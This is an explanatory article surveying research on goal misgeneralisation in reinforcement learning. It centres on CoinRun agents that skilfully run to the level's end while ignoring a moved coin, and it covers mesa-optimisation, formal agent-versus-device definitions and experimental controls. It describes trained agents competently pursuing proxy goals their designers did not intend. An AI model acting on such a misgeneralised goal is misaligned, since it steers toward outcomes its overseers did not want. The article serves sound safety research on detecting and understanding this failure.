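# Empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning

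## What had to be shown, and why nothing had shown it by 2021

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform video game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right end of each level. When they moved the coin to random positions, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

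Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them towards a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training reward was correct. AI safety researchers had argued since 2019 that this could happen, and several had sketched experiments that might show it. As far as Koch and colleagues knew, they were the first to demonstrate it explicitly.

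### How an agent learns, and what a test changes

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and receiving a score. At each step it observes its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The reward function R: S × A × S → ℝ determines this number from the current state, the action and the next state. In CoinRun the reward is zero until the agent touches the coin. An episode is one attempt at a level, which ends when the agent succeeds, dies or runs out of time. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. In CoinRun the network takes in the pixels of the game screen and outputs a probability for each possible move.

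Training adjusts the network's weights so that episodes earn more reward. Koch and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm from 2017, with an actor-critic network. One output, the actor, chooses the next move, and the other, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come from the present state. After each batch of play, PPO raises the probability of moves that turned out better than the critic estimated and lowers the probability of moves that turned out worse. It also limits the size of each change. At the setting Koch and colleagues chose, pushing a move's probability more than 20 per cent away from its value during play does not improve the training objective any further. The critic is used only in training and does not pick moves, so the actor can in principle favour moves that lead to states where the critic estimates little reward.

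The reward shapes the agent only through these updates. Once training stops, the weights are fixed and the CoinRun agent runs its policy without access to the reward function. The reward also depends only on what the agent does on the levels it plays. Suppose two policies behave identically on all of those levels, one because it heads for the coin and the other because it heads for the right-hand wall. They earn the same reward, so more training on the same levels gives no basis for choosing between them. Which one the agent learns depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to arrive at one solution among several that fit the data equally well.

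An agent's training distribution is the range of levels it trains on. Levels outside that range are out-of-distribution, and a test on them with no further learning is a zero-shot test. The CoinRun experiment is a zero-shot test in which only the coin's position changed.

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a set of arcade-style games whose levels a program generates randomly, so that layouts and hazards differ. Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. With so much variety, an agent cannot succeed by memorising a series of moves. Procgen was built to measure whether skills carry over to unseen levels of the same kind. Goal misgeneralisation requires such skills, because an agent that has memorised its moves fails in a new environment, and an observer cannot infer its goal from what it does there.

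### Three outcomes in a new environment

In September 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave the example of an agent trained to reach the end of small mazes, each with a green arrow marking the end. The agent is then put in a larger maze, with the arrow somewhere other than the end. It may be unable to navigate a maze of that size, which is capability misgeneralisation. It may reach the end, as the designers wanted. Or it may go to the arrow instead, efficiently and without mistakes.

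Only going to the arrow is goal misgeneralisation, and only because the designers wanted the agent to reach the end. If they had wanted it to find the arrow, the agent that walked to the end would be the faulty one. The small mazes are equally consistent with both goals. The large maze is a distinguishing level, one where the intended goal (the end) and the proxy (the arrow) call for different behaviour.

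An agent that has lost its competence and an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal both score badly on a test, so the score alone cannot distinguish them. The difference matters for safety because, as Koch and colleagues point out, an incompetent agent can do harm only by accident, as when a self-driving car fails to brake, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad states and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

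### Wrong rewards and hidden searches

Reward misspecification is a different fault, in which the reward itself reinforces unwanted behaviour. The standard example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an OpenAI agent found that it could collect more points by circling and hitting targets than by finishing the race. Koch and colleagues distinguish the two faults by how well the agent scores on the reward that trained it. Unwanted behaviour scores highly under a misspecified reward, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly, as when it runs past the coin and receives no reward.

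Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the same contrast as one between incorrect and underspecified feedback. They borrow a scheme that separates what the designers want, the blueprint they build from, and the resulting behaviour. Misspecification is a gap between what they want and the blueprint, and goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the blueprint and the behaviour. In CoinRun, the reward for reaching the coin was already right, so preventing the failure would have required changing the levels rather than the reward.

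Mesa-optimisation is harder to separate from goal misgeneralisation, because much of the early argument about goal misgeneralisation grew out of it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does no such search; its designer did the optimising. A trained network that runs such a search is a mesa-optimiser. Training selects the network for its performance, so its objective may differ from the reward. The paper distinguishes this inner objective from the behavioural objective, which is the one a system appears from the outside to pursue.

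Watching an agent run past a coin provides evidence about its behavioural objective. Showing that the network represents "the end of the level", or searches for a route there, requires separate evidence. Koch and colleagues do not assume that their agents represent a goal explicitly, and treat misaligned learned optimisers as a special case outside their study. Shah and colleagues likewise hold that goal misgeneralisation can occur without internal search.

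### An argument without an experiment

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (June 2019) describes this failure in a thought experiment. An agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might go to the doors, or it might navigate just as reliably to the red objects. A footnote adds that it might also fail to generalise at all. Hubinger and colleagues did not train such an agent. Their closest real example was biological evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans sometimes decide not to have children. They call this an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but caution readers not to rely on it too heavily.

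They left out concrete examples on purpose. They expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so inducing it in a 2019 system would probably take an artificial set-up. Even then, it would be hard to say whether a given model was an optimiser, because there was no precise general definition of one and researchers had little ability to interpret a network's workings. These are good reasons for not attempting to demonstrate a learned search, but much weaker reasons for not running an experiment on behaviour, which the red-door maze example nearly specifies.

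Mikulik (2019) proposed in a companion note, *2-D Robustness*, that robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions, has two dimensions: whether the system's capabilities carry over, and whether its objective still agrees with the one it was trained on. More robustness is then not always better, because for some systems total confusion in a new situation would be preferable to continued competence at the wrong thing. Mikulik still framed the problem in terms of mesa-optimisers, and conceded that there was no obvious way to ground the two dimensions in measurable quantities. Robustness is ordinarily measured by the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, which cannot show which of the two dimensions failed.

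The terminology also moved from internals towards behaviour. Koch and colleagues credit the term "objective robustness" to Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which paired it with "capability robustness", meaning good performance on the behavioural objective in unfamiliar conditions. They called their own results objective robustness failures. The version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022 was titled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and kept the central definition almost word for word, with "goal" in place of "objective". Shah and colleagues used the new name in the same year. It has the advantage of naming the failure itself rather than the property that failed.

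### What Hubinger asked for, and where Shah disagreed

Hubinger made two experimental proposals in September 2019, and in the same month Matthew Barnett suggested a game of keys and chests that Koch and colleagues later built. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) lists possible projects, including one on "objective unidentifiability". The experiment would train an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, test it where those objectives diverge, and look for a proxy that it pursues competently at the expense of the true reward. Part of the motive was to find a clear case that would help persuade people the problem was real.

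In his fuller proposal, the one with the green arrow, Hubinger described what such an experiment would need. The environment should contain many proxies that training can barely distinguish from the reward, or cannot distinguish at all. But experimenters must know which proxies are likely in order to build levels that separate them and work out which one the agent follows. These requirements are hard to meet together, and Hubinger expected the search for a suitable environment to take up a large part of the project. He also wanted the environment to be natural enough that nobody could attribute the result to a contrived set-up, and suggested a physics sandbox, with Minecraft and simple gridworlds as alternatives. Finally, the architecture had to be able to generalise, which he took to mean that it could learn a search algorithm. He thought the experiment might need a network layer that solves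 optimisation problems by construction.

He had guesses about the result as well. Agents would favour proxies that are easy to optimise and simple to specify in terms of their input. Some proxies raise the true reward as a side effect: a cleaning robot that aims to sweep as often as possible will leave a clean room. Others make the true reward a means to the proxy, as with a robot that wants a full dustpan and therefore cleans the room. Hubinger expected the sweeping kind to turn up first, because the dustpan kind requires planning ahead. (Koch and colleagues later use "instrumental" the other way round, for a proxy that is a means to the reward, such as collecting keys that open rewarded chests.)

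Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, had written a similar proposal. He agreed with Hubinger about which failure to look for, but did not think an agent must search internally to have an objective that can fail to generalise. Learned rules of thumb that don't resemble search can also carry over to new situations, and an observer can still infer a behavioural objective from what the agent does. Shah wanted a much more realistic environment, such as Minecraft, because he cared about convincing machine learning researchers in general. He was also less hopeful that existing architectures would learn general skills in simple environments. He thought it more likely than not that an agent would navigate well, to one target or the other, if only the arrow moved, but he expected navigation itself to fail if the maze also grew. He saw less value in cataloguing which proxies networks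 prefer, because with so many candidates ordinary training was almost certain to settle on a wrong one.

Both men later advised the 2021 project and influenced its design. The network had no built-in planner and no memory of earlier frames. This gives some support to Shah's position on search, because the failure occurred without anyone installing a search procedure, though it does not rule out that the network learned one. Procgen is much simpler than Minecraft, and Koch and colleagues call their environments toy examples. CoinRun is still more natural than one might expect of a toy, because the standard game already places the coin at the right-hand end, and the experimenters changed its position only at test time.

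### The triviality objection

If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the agent cannot learn from the reward which of them matters, so it seems odd to be surprised when it heads for the end. Hubinger raised this worry about his own proposal, saying that an experimenter who makes two reward functions agree on all the training data should not be surprised if the agent generalises according to the unintended one. Shah also thought that merely constructing such an environment was not very interesting or surprising.

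Koch and colleagues concede that it may be unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin, but they write that the problem is difficult because the data do not identify the true reward. Richer environments probably also contain proxies that track the reward reliably throughout training and then stop doing so. They compare this with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that infinitely many reward functions can be consistent with the same observed policy in a fixed environment. Amin and Singh later isolated the part of this ambiguity that comes from too little observation, and showed that observing the same agent in environments that work differently reduces it. In goal misgeneralisation, the learner is the one that cannot identify the reward, and the analogous remedy is more varied training.

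The reply is sound as a point about safety, because designers who do not notice that two goals coincide in their training data have no reason to add levels that would separate them, and even a perfect reward function will not reveal the overlap. It does less to show that the CoinRun result is surprising, and the objection is right that an agent which heads for the end of the level has made no error given the evidence it had. The experiment still settled some things that the objection assumes. The agent's skills might not have carried over to the new levels, as Shah feared for larger mazes. The goal an agent will adopt also cannot be predicted from an ambiguous reward alone, so its consistent tendency to head for the end of the level is a finding about inductive bias.

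The objection is also somewhat weaker where the proxy is imperfect. An agent that Koch and colleagues trained to open chests collected keys it did not need, although training had never rewarded it for collecting keys. None of these experiments can show how often the failure occurs. Koch and colleagues say that their experiments prove the failure exists, not that it will occur in problems people care about. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own examples, many of which they designed to produce the failure.

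### Whether earlier results already qualified

An appendix to Shah and colleagues' paper provides a check on the claim to priority, since it collects cases from earlier literature that fit their definition. Most concern image classifiers. One system for judging skin lesions was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another, built to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, was more likely to diagnose it when the image came from a hospital with sicker patients. A third distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, after researchers had deliberately trained it on images of wolves in snow. A fourth, from a controversial attempt to predict criminality from faces, may have learned to distinguish smiles from frowns.

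Several of these predate 2021 by years, and they have the right general structure: the training labels were correct, a proxy correlated with them, and the model followed the proxy. Shah and colleagues say only that one can interpret them as goal misgeneralisation. None involves an agent that acts over time. A classifier gives one answer per image, and the only capability the appendix identifies is detecting image features, so it is hard to distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from being bad at the task. Readers of *2-D Robustness* had the same difficulty in the discussion below the note. One gave a fooled image classifier as an example of a pure failure of capability, and another asked why it was not a failure of objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately.

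The appendix's only entry from reinforcement learning is a replication of the 2021 CoinRun result. The list therefore does not contradict the claim to priority, but it does not cover the whole literature. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners may have known such failures were possible, and an older paper could well describe an agent that did the wrong thing skilfully but not remark on the skill.

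## How to tell a wrong goal from lost competence

A low test score can result from either lost competence or a wrong goal, so an experimenter needs another way to tell them apart. The 2021 CoinRun paper, its 2022 conference version and the paper by Shah and colleagues each give a different test. The tests agree on the clear cases, but they can disagree when the goal is so simple that a reflex could look like pursuit of it, or when the agent could not have reached the intended goal anyway.

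### A goal as an aid to prediction

In the 2021 version, Koch and colleagues identify the agent's behavioural objective with a reward function, R′, that the agent appears to be optimising instead of the training reward. "Appears to be optimising" needs a restriction, because a reward function can be invented to fit any behaviour. For example, a function could give a reward of 1 each time the agent makes the move its own policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Every policy is optimal under the function built from it this way, even a policy that makes the agent walk in circles until time runs out.

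Koch and colleagues exclude such cases using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They say a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal is useful for predicting what it does. "Get to the end of the level" meets this test because someone who knows only this about the agent can predict that it will head right and jump the next pit, even in a level it has never played. "Do whatever this policy does" does not, because nobody can derive a prediction from it without already knowing the policy.

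Someone watching a video of the agent can apply this criterion, but it doesn't specify how useful the description must be or compare it with descriptions that leave goals out. Dennett's borderline case is the thermostat. "It tries to keep the room near 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behaviour well, but so does "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees", which is just as short and mentions no aim. An agent that runs to the right until it meets a wall raises the same difficulty.

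### Agents against devices

David Krueger, who joined the project after the 2021 preprint, proposed a formal definition that makes this comparison explicit. It uses a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) for calculating, from behaviour alone, the probability that a system is an agent. They call a system an agent when they describe it by the function it optimises, and a device when they describe it by how its outputs depend on its inputs. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws predict its path, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is better described as an agent, because it plays at a high level even without search, and "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than its enormous list of weights.

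Under Definition 2.1 in the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the test environment is low and its trajectories there are more probable under a mixture of agents than under a mixture of devices. A trajectory τ is the record of what the system observed and did. The two mixtures are weighted averages over many hypotheses:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) · ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

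p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) · ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | d) dε

In the upper formula, R runs over possible goals and η_agt(R) is the observer's prior weight on each goal. In the lower one, d runs over possible devices, each a table that assigns an action to every observation. At each step, the hypothetical agent makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise makes the best move for its goal. A device follows its table with the same error rate. Because ε is integrated out, the observer doesn't need to know the error rate in advance. If the observer initially considers the two kinds of description equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

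A small invented example shows how the numbers behave. Suppose a system has four possible moves, only one of them is best at each step towards some goal, and the system makes the best move ten times in a row. An agent with error rate e makes the best move with probability 1 − 3e/4, because one random move in four happens to be the right one. The likelihood of the whole path is then

∫₀¹ (1 − 3e/4)¹⁰ de ≈ 0.12.

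Uniformly random moves would produce the same path with probability 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million. (Orseau and colleagues use a different error rule, under which an erring agent never picks the best move by chance. Their rule gives a likelihood of 1/11, about 0.09, instead of 0.12.) But the observer does not know the goal beforehand and has to divide the prior probability among all the candidate goals. With 400 candidate squares, of which only one fits the path, the likelihood drops to 0.12/400, or 0.0003. That is still about 300 times the probability under random moves.

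The definition compares agents with devices, though, and devices can fit a path much better than random moves do. Suppose the ten steps run straight down a dead-end corridor. A device with the rule "if the way ahead is clear, keep going" matches every step. Only four reactions to a clear way ahead are possible, so this rule gets a quarter of the weight, and the device mixture gives the path a probability of about 0.12/4, or 0.03. That is a hundred times the agent mixture's 0.0003. If the route instead turns at some junctions and goes straight on at others that look the same from close up, no single reaction matches all of it. Each such turn lowers the probability under the device mixture, while the probability under the agent mixture stays at 0.0003.

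This is a problem for the best-known demonstration, CoinRun. Koch and colleagues describe what the agent learned as an "action space proxy", roughly "move right". If a short table of reactions, such as going right and jumping whenever something is in the way, predicted the agent's behaviour as well as the goal "reach the end of the level" does, the agent would be a device under Definition 2.1. Its failure would then not be goal misgeneralisation, however skilful it looks on video. The problem is much smaller for an agent that finds its way through a branching maze to an object in an unpredictable place.

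Orseau and colleagues tested their method on hand-made trajectories in a gridworld, a flat map of squares, with four coloured balloons as the only candidate goals. Their devices register only what is directly in front of them and their own last move. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so lower means a better fit, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. For a system that ran in circles for 25 steps, the device mixture scored 18.0 and the agent mixture 37.5. For one that turned whenever it met a wall, the scores were 20.1 and 45.6, although an onlooker might well say that it wanted to avoid walls. The agent mixture fit better for a system that went straight to the magenta balloon, scoring 11.3 against 18.2 for devices. The method also tolerates some clumsiness. The agent mixture still fit better, by 72.0 to 83.5, for a system that took 66 steps to reach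 the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough.

The test can mistake an agent that changes goals for a device. On one trajectory, which headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, a mixture of agents with fixed goals scored 92.1, much worse than the devices' 64.5. The agent score improved to 30.3 once Orseau and colleagues allowed the hypothetical agents to switch goals occasionally. Langosco and colleagues leave this allowance out of their own calculation, so their version could classify an agent that divides its effort between two goals as a device. Trained agents sometimes behave this way. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that their choice among these goals was often inexplicable.

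### The check on scripted trajectories

Langosco and colleagues used a 20-by-20 gridworld to test whether the definition separates the two kinds of failure. Orseau ran the experiment to their specification. They fixed a usual start square and a usual goal square, and generated four types of trajectory. In the in-distribution type, the goal is in its usual place and the system takes the shortest path to it from a random square. In the misgeneralising type, the goal is moved to a random square but the system still takes the shortest path to the usual goal square, much as their trained maze agent did. In the robust type, the system takes the shortest path to the goal's new position.

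The remaining type imitates a policy that has memorised only one route. It starts on a random square and moves uniformly at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses the memorised route, which it then follows to the goal. The candidate goals were all the accessible squares, plus "wherever the goal is now".

| Scripted trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
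| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classifies all four types as Langosco and colleagues intended. For the misgeneralising trajectories, the agent mixture leads by 15.9, a factor of about eight million. (The paper does not explain why these score 14.1 when the in-distribution ones score 5.7, since its appendix generates both sets of moves by the same rule. The agents' lead over the devices is about the same in both cases.)

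The result for capability failure is much weaker, with odds of about 14 to 1 in favour of a device. Fifty uniformly random moves among four options have a negative log-likelihood of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, so the device mixture's score of 69 means that it predicts these trajectories only about as well as random guessing would. Orseau and colleagues had found the same with 100 random moves, for which both mixtures scored slightly worse than chance and the device mixture scored slightly better than the agent mixture. The label "device" therefore covers both systems with reliable reflexes and systems with no pattern in their behaviour. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to exclude non-agents, but it makes the label a poor description of what went wrong.

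The misgeneralising and robust trajectories receive the same probability of coming from an agent, as they should, because both systems pursue a goal competently. Only the misgeneralising system has low test reward, which is the other half of the definition of goal misgeneralisation. To learn which goal that system pursues, the observer has to compare the candidate goals within the agent mixture.

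These trajectories were all scripted rather than produced by a neural network, and the agent-like ones follow exact shortest paths, the behaviour that the agent mixture predicts best. The check shows that the formula works on ideal cases. Langosco and colleagues did not compute the mixtures for the agents they trained on Procgen, and they acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Scoring a candidate goal requires finding the best move towards it at every step, which is quick in a gridworld but in CoinRun would mean solving the game again for each candidate. The trained agents in the 2022 paper therefore count as goal-directed by the informal standard of 2021, because assuming that they are heading for the end of the level predicts what they do.

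### Whether the agent could have done the right thing

Definition 2.1 can count a lack of skill as goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the test puts the coin on a ledge higher than any the agent met in training. The agent goes straight to the spot below the coin, tries to jump up, and fails until time runs out. Its reward is low and a goal predicts its movements well, so its behaviour meets the definition, even though it was pursuing the coin all along and lacked the skill to reach it.

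Shah and colleagues close the gap by requiring that the model could have achieved the intended goal in the test setting. They call a model capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with teaching the task from scratch. They define a goal as a task that the model already performs well without any tuning. Goals consistent with its behaviour in training are train goals, and those consistent with its behaviour in the test are test goals. Many train goals can fit the same behaviour, and a good test eliminates most of them. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model is capable of the intended goal in the test setting, but its behaviour there fits a different goal instead. The agent under the ledge no longer counts as a case of goal misgeneralisation, unless light tuning would get it up to the coin.

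Shah and colleagues wanted their examples to have three properties. The model should behave well in training but badly in the test, which they call misgeneralisation. It should have robust capabilities, meaning clear skills that it visibly keeps in the test. It should also have an attributable goal, meaning a non-trivial task on which its test behaviour is near-optimal. These properties don't depend on a reward function or on actions over time, so the definition also covers language models and, if read loosely, the image classifiers in their appendix.

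The added condition is a clear improvement in principle, but it is hard to test because "quickly" has no fixed value and tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal one. An experimenter would have to give the same tuning to an untrained network and show that the trained one learns much faster. In CoinRun, Koch and colleagues instead trained separate agents on levels where the coin was sometimes placed randomly, and these agents learned to fetch it. This shows that the architecture can learn the intended goal, but not how quickly the original agent would have learned it. The condition is still plausibly met in CoinRun, since an agent that can cross a level without dying has most of the skills it needs to touch a coin along the way.

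The attributable-goal condition also requires judgement about which tasks count as non-trivial. A researcher who watches the test first and names the task afterwards will nearly always find something that the agent did well. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a case study that builds on the maze experiments, cites both papers but uses only the informal one-sentence definition. How convincing a demonstration is then depends mostly on the design of the experiment.

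### What an experiment has to control for

The test has to be zero-shot, so that the agent's behaviour reflects only its original training. The tuning that Shah and colleagues describe should be done afterwards, on a copy of the agent.

Competence needs a measure that does not depend on the reward. In CoinRun, Koch and colleagues counted episodes in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it reached the end of the level without the coin. It also helps to know what lost competence looks like in the same game. In slides for their 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues presented the moved-coin result alongside an example of a capability failure, a version of CoinRun in which they altered the contrast of the agent's observations. A valid measure of competence should fall when the agent can no longer see properly.

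An agent can reach a target by chance in two ways, and each needs its own baseline. An agent that moves at random will sometimes reach a target, especially in a small maze, so an experimenter has to show that the trained agent reaches the supposed proxy more often than random moves would. In CoinRun, a skilful agent that is indifferent to the coin will also run into it quite often, because the coin lies on its route. A random baseline does not help here, because a random player rarely gets far. The right comparison is with an agent that travels just as well but cannot respond to the coin, which is why Shah and colleagues used an invisible coin in their replication.

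A single trained agent is enough to prove that goal misgeneralisation can happen. To show that a training method favours one goal over another, the experimenter has to repeat the training with several random seeds, because the outcome may depend on the random starting weights. The experimenter then has to report how many of the resulting agents pursued each goal. Testing one agent on a thousand levels measures that agent's behaviour precisely but provides little evidence about agents from other training runs.

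Experimenters also have to test rival hypotheses about which proxy goal the agent learned, preferably ones they wrote down before the test. A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin might be heading for the end of the level, for the wall that marks it, or simply to the right. All three goals produce the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so each needs a test level where pursuing it would look different from pursuing the others. Experimenters should also test for the intended goal, because an agent can pursue it some of the time. If Dorn and colleagues are right that mixtures of goals are common, an experimenter who looks for one goal per agent will often report whichever goal the agent happened to pursue in the test levels chosen.

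Finally, contact with an object is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it. Placing the object off the agent's route, so that collecting it takes extra time, gives better evidence, and varying the distance to see how far the agent will go gives better evidence still. If the agent makes a long detour for one object and none for another at the same distance, an observer can infer that it prefers the first. (The study of 108 maze agents, discussed later, tests whether such preferences are coherent.) The detour also has to reduce the reward enough to matter. Langosco and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, which means that a reward loses 0.1 per cent of its value for each step of delay. A detour of 50 steps therefore lowers the reward's value by less than 5 per cent, and an agent that makes one may have learned little more than that wandering has almost no effect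 on its reward.

### Whether these agents have goals at all

Many readers will object that a network which maps pixels to button presses doesn't want anything. The usual philosophical sense of "agency" supports them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agency in a very broad sense exists wherever things act on each other, but the term usually means the performance of intentional actions. On many accounts, an intentional action must be caused by beliefs and desires, and nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent has either. A more technical form of the objection is that the network is a fixed function from observations to move probabilities, which Orseau and colleagues would call a device.

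Orseau and colleagues accept the technical premise. They hold that any physical system can be described as a device or as an agent, and they ask which description makes better sense of its behaviour for a given observer. AlphaGo's policy network is also a fixed function, but an opponent who refuses to think of it as trying to win will predict its moves badly. The researchers' answer is openly subjective, since it depends on the observer's prior weights and on which devices and goals the observer considers. In the corridor example, the device description was favoured by a hundred to one with 400 candidate goals, but with only four, neither description would have been favoured. The claim that a system "is an agent" is therefore incomplete until the observer has specified the alternatives.

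These replies do not address a stronger sense of "goal". In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes. Model-free policies, such as the CoinRun agent's, were not built to predict the consequences of their moves. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann consider how far such policies nonetheless plan in this way an important open question. They cite evidence that the ingredients can appear anyway, such as representations that help navigation networks plan routes in unfamiliar surroundings. Their argument does not depend on whether existing networks plan towards internal goals, because they expect such goals to become much more common as systems improve.

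Passing these behavioural tests therefore does not show that an agent plans, as the objection says. It also does not show that the agent would persist if its usual route were blocked, but an experimenter can test that by blocking the route and seeing whether the agent finds another way to the same place. Still, a designer whose system reliably steers towards the wrong outcome in new environments has a practical problem, whether or not the system wants that outcome.

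### Whether this is only shortcut learning

Before 2021, machine learning researchers already used the term "shortcut learning" for something very similar. A network learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data, and it fails when the two no longer occur together. One classifier, for example, recognised wolves by the snow in the photos. If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, an agent that learns to go to the end of the level has also taken a shortcut, and on this view a new term is unnecessary.

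The researchers who use the new term largely concede the point about causes. Langosco and colleagues cite the work on shortcuts and on underspecification, where many learnable patterns fit the training data equally well, and describe goal misgeneralisation as one form of out-of-distribution failure. They call it unavoidable in CoinRun and in their mazes unless the inductive biases happen to match what the designers intended. Ngo and colleagues likewise attribute the known cases to spurious correlations between the reward and features of the environment, and give "observational overfitting" as another name for this.

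They defend the distinction between lost competence and a wrong goal because the term "shortcut learning" covers both. Ngo and colleagues give a reason the difference should matter to engineers as well. They imagine a policy that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the result of each action and one that estimates the reward that result will bring. Better predictions would normally make such a policy safer in new situations, because it would make fewer blunders. But if the reward estimates are systematically biased, better predictions make matters worse by letting the policy plan more effectively for the wrong outcome.

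That is a good argument for distinguishing the two failures in systems that plan. It applies less directly to the Procgen agents, which were not built with separate parts for predicting outcomes and judging them, and whose skills and goal may depend on the same weights. For these agents, the reason to treat a wrong goal as a separate category is that skills remain after the shortcut fails.

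## CoinRun: the coin and the end of the level

Karl Cobbe and colleagues describe CoinRun's rules in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Moving enemies and fixed hazards, such as buzzsaws and lava, lie between the start and the coin. Colliding with any of them kills the player's character. A level lasts at most 1,000 time steps.

Koch and colleagues used the Procgen version of the game, where the coin is worth 10 points. In their test levels, they put the coin only in places the character could reach. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses the same training and test environments to study agents that ask a supervisor for help, and calls these environments the flagship pair for demonstrating goal misgeneralisation.

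The agent's actor and critic share a stack of image-processing layers and then separate. The network is feedforward and has no memory, so the agent keeps no record of a coin that has scrolled off the screen.

### Counting the misses

Shah and colleagues published videos of their replication in which the agent runs past the coin, reaches the end of the level and earns nothing before time runs out. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show a level in which their agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies on the ground behind it, still visible on the screen.

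Koch and colleagues counted an episode as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as a goal failure if it reached the end of the level without the coin. This undercounts the episodes in which the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, for two reasons. Touching the coin ends the level, so an agent that runs into it by accident counts as successful. And an agent that runs past the coin and then dies on a buzzsaw counts only as a capability failure.

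Accidental successes are common. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in the same way as Koch and colleagues and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. They also tested a program they had written to move right, jump right or move down and to the right at random, without using the screen, and it collected the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels. The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance if the program played a similar number of levels, but Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards and not getting stuck, which would let it reach a few more coins.

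A success rate of 59 per cent is therefore very weak evidence of what the agent was pursuing. It is also weak evidence of skill, since a program that cannot see does almost as well. The evidence for skill comes from ordinary levels. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained similar agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new ones. Two agents trained on 100 levels completed 62 and 64 per cent of the new levels, while two trained on 100,000 completed more than 99 per cent. If an agent trained on 100,000 levels misses four coins in ten, lack of skill alone does not explain it.

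### An invisible coin

The program that always moves right dies in places where a trained agent would survive. For this reason, Langosco and colleagues' baseline in the 2022 version of their paper was a trained agent that could touch the coin but not see it.

Even the agent trained with no randomly placed coins missed visible coins less often than the invisible-coin baseline. An agent that ignored the coin would miss both equally often, so the original description, that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely", is slightly too strong. Seeing the coin affects the agent's behaviour, but not enough to make it collect the coin reliably. Perhaps the agent learned some moves for the last few steps before the coin and still uses them when it happens to pass close to one.

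Shah and colleagues ran the same comparison and found nearly identical average rewards with the coin visible and invisible. They concluded that their agent collected coins only by bumping into them. The two results differ less than they seem to, because a small difference in how often an agent misses the coin would still leave the average rewards close. Shah and colleagues also used a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and gave their network a memory. They averaged over ten random seeds and kept the best-scoring version of the network from each training run. Any of these differences could have removed a weak response to the coin.

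Shah and colleagues' agent could remember coins that had left the screen, but it ran past them too. This is evidence against the explanation that the 2021 agent ran past coins because it forgot them as soon as they were out of view.

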